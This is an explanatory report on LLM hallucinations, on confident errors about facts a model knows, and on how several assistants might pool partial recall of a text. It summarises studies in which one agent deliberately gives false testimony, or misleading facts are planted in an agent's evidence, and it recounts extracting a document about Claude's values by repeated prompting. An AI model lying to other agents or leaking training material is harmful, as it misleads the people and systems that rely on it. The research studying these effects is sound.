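A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has stored the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) call such errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) examine these errors in more detail, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set based on real web searches.

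To find out what a model knew, the researchers had it answer each question six times, once by taking the most probable tokens and five times by sampling. They counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and as unknown if none were. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each knew about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and a third of those in Natural Questions.

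The researchers then asked the known questions again after a different opening text. Some told the model to be accurate, while others imitated a hesitant user or ordinary requests for help. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described students who only needed to pass a test. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

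Besides changing the opening text, the second test showed the model one worked example before each question, where the first had shown three, so some of the errors may come from the shorter prompt.

The researchers checked whether the models had the knowledge by steering their internal states towards those that accompanied correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the TriviaQA errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Since steering adds no facts, the difference supports the division into known and unknown. But steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected, so it does not confirm the label of any individual question.

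The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They used equal numbers of each, which made the threshold stricter, so that fewer errors would count as certain. Even so, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The earlier paper found between 10% and 40%.

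Those percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. Multiplying the highest share by the highest error rate after ordinary requests suggests that errors made with certainty affect at most about 5% of the questions a model knows the answer to. That is still a lot for someone checking the charter's 40 points, because they can't tell which answers are affected.

Instruction tuning seems to make a model's certainty a worse guide to whether it recalled a detail or invented it. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Using a larger model may not help, since Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma 2 9B.

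The high-certainty errors also overlapped across different opening texts significantly more than randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, so they were more than noise. With Llama on Natural Questions, for example, the sets of high-certainty errors from two openings overlapped by 25.7% on average when the researchers measured certainty by first-token probability, compared with 5.1% for the random sets.

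Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, errors of this kind would be semantic illusions, because the model can answer correctly in another setting. They are a reason to vary a prompt's wording as well as repeat it. Ten repetitions of one prompt might all produce "30 days", while a differently worded prompt produces "21 days". The reader would then know there was a problem, but not which figure to believe.

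Simhi and colleagues also measured what share of high-certainty errors various remedies could prevent. Most of these remedies make the model abstain. Those based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty ones, partly because the researchers had selected those errors for their certainty. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer, or otherwise tried to improve its accuracy, did worst.

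Probes on the models' internal states did better, and lost little of their accuracy on errors the models made with certainty. Raising the share of such errors in a probe's training examples to 65% improved the results further, but the probes still missed many errors. Using a probe requires access to a model's internal states. Readers who can only question a model repeatedly have a weaker method. In the earlier comparison by Simhi and colleagues, a method based on the variety of sampled answers missed more errors than those based on probability or entropy.

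### A long text from Claude Opus 4.5

Consistency can still be a useful clue that a model is recalling a text, especially a long one. In late 2025, Richard Weiss found that Claude Opus 4.5 would produce a text of about 14,000 tokens about its own values and Anthropic's aims for it. He had seen earlier Claude models invent material about their instructions. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing remark in brackets.

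Agreement between samples over a long passage is much stronger evidence of recall than agreement on a single number, because a model guessing a notice period has few plausible values to choose from, while one inventing a long text could continue differently at almost any point. Even if each token had a 99.9% probability, the model would reproduce a particular 14,000-token text less than once in a million attempts. The strength of this evidence depends on how much randomness the sampling allows, because without any randomness the model would repeat an invented text as faithfully as a real one.

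Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had been working on the document, then confirmed that it was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said most of the extracted versions were "pretty faithful" to the original, but not always completely accurate. The repetition had correctly suggested a real source, but it could not show which passages were inaccurate, because a model may repeat those as consistently as the accurate ones. Finding the errors required the original, which Anthropic had not yet published.

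## When several assistants each know part of a text

A reader without the original can ask a second assistant, which may have kept parts of the text that the first one lost. Whether two assistants know more than one depends on where their knowledge comes from:

- Different models may have different fragments in their weights. One developer's training data may have included the charter itself, another's only the law blog, and a third's only the newspaper articles.
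- Assistants may have different documents in their prompts. One might have the chapter on meetings, and another the chapter on appeals. Researchers usually call assistants that work together like this agents.
- Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same gaps. Their answers may still vary because of random sampling, but no copy has kept anything that the others lack.

Most experiments on cooperation put the fragments in prompts, and many give them to copies of a single model. There is much less evidence about fragments stored in the models' weights.

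### Three assistants and one notice period

Suppose a reader asks three assistants for the charter's notice period, and each knows it with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them know is

P(k) = C(3, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6³⁻ᵏ

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k assistants out of three. The result then depends on what the others do.

| Assistants who know | Probability | The others say they don't know | The others invent different answers | The others invent the same answer |
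|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | No answer | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | 43.2% | Right | Right one time in three | Wrong |
| 2 | 28.8% | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | 6.4% | Right | Right | Right |
| Group is right | | 78.4% | 49.6% | 35.2% |

If the assistants who don't know the answer say so, the group never states anything false, and it has the answer unless none of them knows it. The probability that at least one knows it is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

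If the assistants that don't know the answer invent one instead, the group has to vote. When only one assistant knows and the other two invent different answers, each answer gets one vote. If the group breaks ties at random, it picks the right answer a third of the time, so its overall chance of being right is 0.064 + 0.288 + 0.432/3 = 0.496. If the other two both invent "30 days", the right answer loses by two votes to one, and the overall chance falls to 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

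A single assistant would be right 40% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when the assistants invent the same false number. Unanimity then also suggests an error, since all three assistants agree in 28% of cases, and in 77% of those they agree on the false number.

The assumption of independence fails for copies of one model. In the extreme case, either all the copies know the answer or none do, so the group knows it 40% of the time, however many copies the reader asks.

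Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. If two assistants who invent an answer choose the same one with probability s, the vote is right with probability

0.352 + 0.432 × (1 − s)/3 = 0.496 − 0.144s

Three assistants are then worse than one if s is above two-thirds. Real assistants can reach at most 78.4%, because models differ widely in how often they abstain.

### How often models make the same mistake

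*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to s on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

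When s is 0.6, the vote in the example is right 41% of the time, hardly better than a single assistant. The comparison is rough, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers, far fewer than an open question.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Answers from the three strongest assistants on the market may therefore be less independent than their different brands suggest.

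Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that the answer key marked wrong. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Other questions have a wrong option that almost every model tends to choose.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting options by comparing each pair's agreement with that of the other models on the same question. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. Their predictor came from the models' replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. They compressed the replies of two models separately and together, and calculated

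NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the length of a text after compression. Replies with many patterns in common compress well together and have a low distance. The researchers then removed the part of this distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the replies alone predicted almost nothing about shared errors. The result is correlational, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance, but it suggests that the companies behind two assistants are a poor guide to whether their errors are independent.

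Two other studies looked directly at whether models share inventions. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), a model made up a concept and wrote a multiple-choice question about it. The 13 models tested chose the intended answer 54% of the time on average, although no correct answer existed and guessing would give 25%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the Rust programming language, where models were free to write any name. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions.

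So s probably varies a lot with the kind of detail. Because notice periods have few plausible values, several assistants could easily all guess 30 days. They would be less likely to invent the same name for the person who chaired the Review Panel in its first year.

### Fragments in the weights

Limited searches found no study in which assistants talk to each other to combine the fragments of a text that each recalls from its weights. The closest evidence comes from comparing what different models recall separately.

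For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. One website, for example, gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The researchers put the questions to 32 models without giving them any sources. They counted recall as complete if a model gave every documented account, and as partial if it gave some but not all. "Partial recall" has a broader meaning in this report.

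The best model, Kimi K3, gave complete answers to 52.4% of the questions and partial answers to 45.3%. If different models leave out different accounts, an assistant that recalls only one date could get the missing one from another assistant.

Pan and colleagues scored each model separately, so their results do not show how often using several assistants would help. They found that models favour the account that appears in more documents, so several assistants may all recall the same date and all omit another.

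*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested pairs of models on questions about social norms. Counting an answer as correct when either model got it right improved accuracy over single models by 22.5% on average. A group of assistants could not choose answers this way without already knowing which were right. Luck can also account for part of the gain, because the questions have so few possible answers. If two models guess at random on a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 75% of the time.

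### Fragments in the prompts

Research on groups of agents uses a task from social psychology called the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. A group must choose among several options. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, while the facts that only single members know, taken together, point to the right one. Human groups often fail because they mostly discuss what they all already know.

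Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this into a benchmark called HiddenBench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation:

1. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, although there is a driveway too.
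2. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge. Another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, the private facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

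HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 of those that GPT-4.1 solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share of them.

Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only part of the information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all of it. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while the same model with all the information reached 98.1%.

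To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts well enough once they had them, but without that step they tended to agree on an answer before sharing their private facts. Merely instructing the agents to share everything worked less well. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% on the three tasks the researchers wrote themselves.

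The researchers also report that larger groups do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. But they tested each group size above four on just five tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five, so the trend is uncertain.

Forced disclosure worked in HiddenBench because everything the agents disclosed was true. An assistant with partial recall of the charter has no list of what it knows, so making it disclose everything would produce many invented points along with its 14 correct ones.

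### What agents fail to pass on

An assistant can also pass on a fact in a form that makes it useless. Suppose one assistant knows that the charter requires 21 days' notice of a meeting, and another knows how many days' notice the public body gave. Neither can tell alone whether the notice was long enough. If each reports only a 50% chance that it was, the group learns nothing, but if they share the two numbers, they can work out the answer.

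Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, compared two ways for agents to share what they know, using customers' orders and the specifications of the products delivered. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, even when the probabilities were exact, while passing on the underlying facts gave the right answer in all 60.

It can also help if an agent first asks for the information it needs. In another of their tasks, one agent had a table of entries and another knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, sending as much of the table as possible got 74 out of 100 answers right, while asking for the entry first got all 100 right. Asking first had no advantage when small tables were written more compactly.

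Receiving the information did not guarantee that a model would use it correctly. One model, given a complete table of 1,024 entries, answered 22 of 25 questions correctly and needed a higher limit on reasoning to get all 25 right.

Probabilities are still better than answers alone if they are calibrated, meaning that claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, showed this in a mathematical model and in a maze that two agents had to solve from different partial views. But before the researchers corrected them, the probabilities that language models stated in words were often no more useful than naming a move. Models also tend to state high confidence in wrong answers about facts, so an assistant's "90% sure" is a poor substitute for the text of the clause its answer is based on.

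Having to communicate lowers performance even when no agent holds private information. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had three agents tell a fourth how to build a structure from blocks. When all four could see every view of the target, the structures were 40% or 46% complete, depending on the model. A single builder with the same views reached 92% or 93%. The gap overstates the effect of communication, because the single builder also received a short list of useful moves at every step.

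### How a false claim spreads

So far, the agents' information has been true. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when one agent lies. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves, but each agent had seen only some of the moves. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5.

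When every agent was honest, 72.5% of the groups reached a majority for the right place. This fell to 14.2% when an agent that had seen the final move gave false testimony. About half of the groups that failed after false testimony reached a majority for the false place, and the rest ended without agreement. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest groups and worst in the deceived ones.

Part of this fall occurred because the lie replaced a true report that the agent would otherwise have given the others. But the other agents also adopted the false testimony more readily than the matching true testimony, and honest agents kept repeating it after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own reduced false majorities but did not help the groups find the truth.

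A confabulating assistant does not intend to mislead anyone, but to the other assistants its claim would look much like a deliberately misleading one, because both are specific, confident statements from a source that seems to know. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that one such claim can do a lot of damage, though their experiment did not test a confabulating assistant.

The damage may also go unnoticed for a while. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents medical and disaster-response questions after planting misleading facts in one agent's evidence and in the shared notes. The groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly on average, but they identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% for the accuracy of their shared record.

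The groups often got the right answer because the question did not depend on the false facts. Three assistants might likewise explain the two stages of appeal correctly while their notes still contained the incorrect "30 days' notice for meetings", which would cause an error only when someone asked about meetings. When Wan and colleagues had models write broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record.

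### Labels that state where a claim comes from

One remedy is for each assistant to label its claims as "read", "recalled" or "inferred". If one assistant has read "21 days" and two others recall "30 days", the group could then trust the one that read it instead of following the majority.

An assistant that invents "30 days" will probably label it "recalled", because confabulations carry no mark that distinguishes them from real memories. "Read" is the only one of the three labels that others can easily verify, because the assistant can quote the clause and software can check that the quotation appears in its prompt.

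*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) provides evidence that this check matters more than the label. In one experiment, an agent's report was in the correct format but contradicted the record the agent had seen. Comparing reports with the original records raised accuracy by 50 percentage points over checking the format alone. Relying on a label without checking it is closer to checking only the format.

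Labels should also name the original source, so that a group does not count the same claim several times. If three assistants all rely on one newspaper article, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the article itself. Han tested groups in which several reports repeated one misleading clue. With verification, a model with 8 billion parameters was 68 points more accurate than one with 70 billion that reasoned over the unverified reports. The tasks were small and artificial, and the right record was always available.

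*BASIS* (2026) adds an instruction to HiddenBench, asking agents to separate reported observations from interpretations. The same instruction asks them to consider what the other agents know and believe, so a change in accuracy would not show the effect of labelling alone. The three labels are a reasonable proposal, but they still need a direct test.

### Sending the question to the assistant that has the text

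If one assistant has the charter in its prompt, it should answer the question, and the others' recollections add very little. In another of Han's experiments, the answer followed from 16 clues that the system divided among several agents. Accuracy was 26% when the division covered 36% of the clues that mattered, 96% when it covered 76%, and 100% when it covered all of them. Using a stronger model could not make up for missing clues.

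To route questions this way, a group needs to know who knows what. Psychologists call this shared awareness transactive memory, a term Wegner introduced in 1987. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) builds a version for agents, in which the system consults a profile of each agent's abilities when it assigns work. Such directories need upkeep. *Hivemind* (2026) notes that in human organisations they go out of date and people quietly stop using them.

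For documents in prompts, software can keep the directory accurate by recording which assistant has which file. For knowledge in the weights, each entry would have to be based on testing what that model knows of that document, and a new version of the model would make the entry obsolete. An assistant's claim to know the charter can't safely replace the test.

If there is no directory, the group can change how it discusses the question. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which each agent first shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading answer may be wrong. After two rounds, the agents sum up the evidence and vote. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks from between 4% and 17% to between 73% and 80% for three models.

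Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, instead use a controller to choose what the discussion needs next and who should speak. When the discussion needs new evidence, the controller picks the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is the most likely to have something left to share. They report better decisions than with fixed turns on tasks of this type. Their statistical guarantee covers the choice of the next step in the discussion, not whether the final answer is true.

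### Checking disagreements against the source

When the charter is available but slow to consult, the reader can have the assistants answer first, then look up only the points where they disagree. The example of the three assistants shows how well this works if none of them abstains.

| When the assistants don't know | Answers to look up | Right after checking | Wrong and unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
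| They invent different answers | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |
| They invent the same answer | 72.0% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| They are copies with the same gaps and the same invention | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If the assistants' invented answers always differ, the reader catches every error but has to look up nearly everything. If they coincide, checking disagreements raises accuracy from the 35.2% of a simple vote to 78.4%, but misses every case in which no assistant knew the answer. The copies never disagree, so nothing prompts a check. A reader should therefore also look up some unanimous answers, especially on points with only a few plausible values.

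Wan and colleagues' system first compares the agents' evidence to find the unreliable agent, without waiting for a disagreement about each fact. It then breaks the shared notes into single facts, removes any that the remaining evidence does not support, and answers from what is left. This identified the unreliable agent about four times as accurately on average, improved the shared record by 83%, and raised accuracy on the questions by 18%.

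In the main tests, exactly one agent was unreliable, and the others had evidence that could expose it. Assistants answering from their weights, however, may all share the same false belief. If all three recall 30 days, comparing their recollections will reinforce the error, and they will need the text of the charter to correct it.
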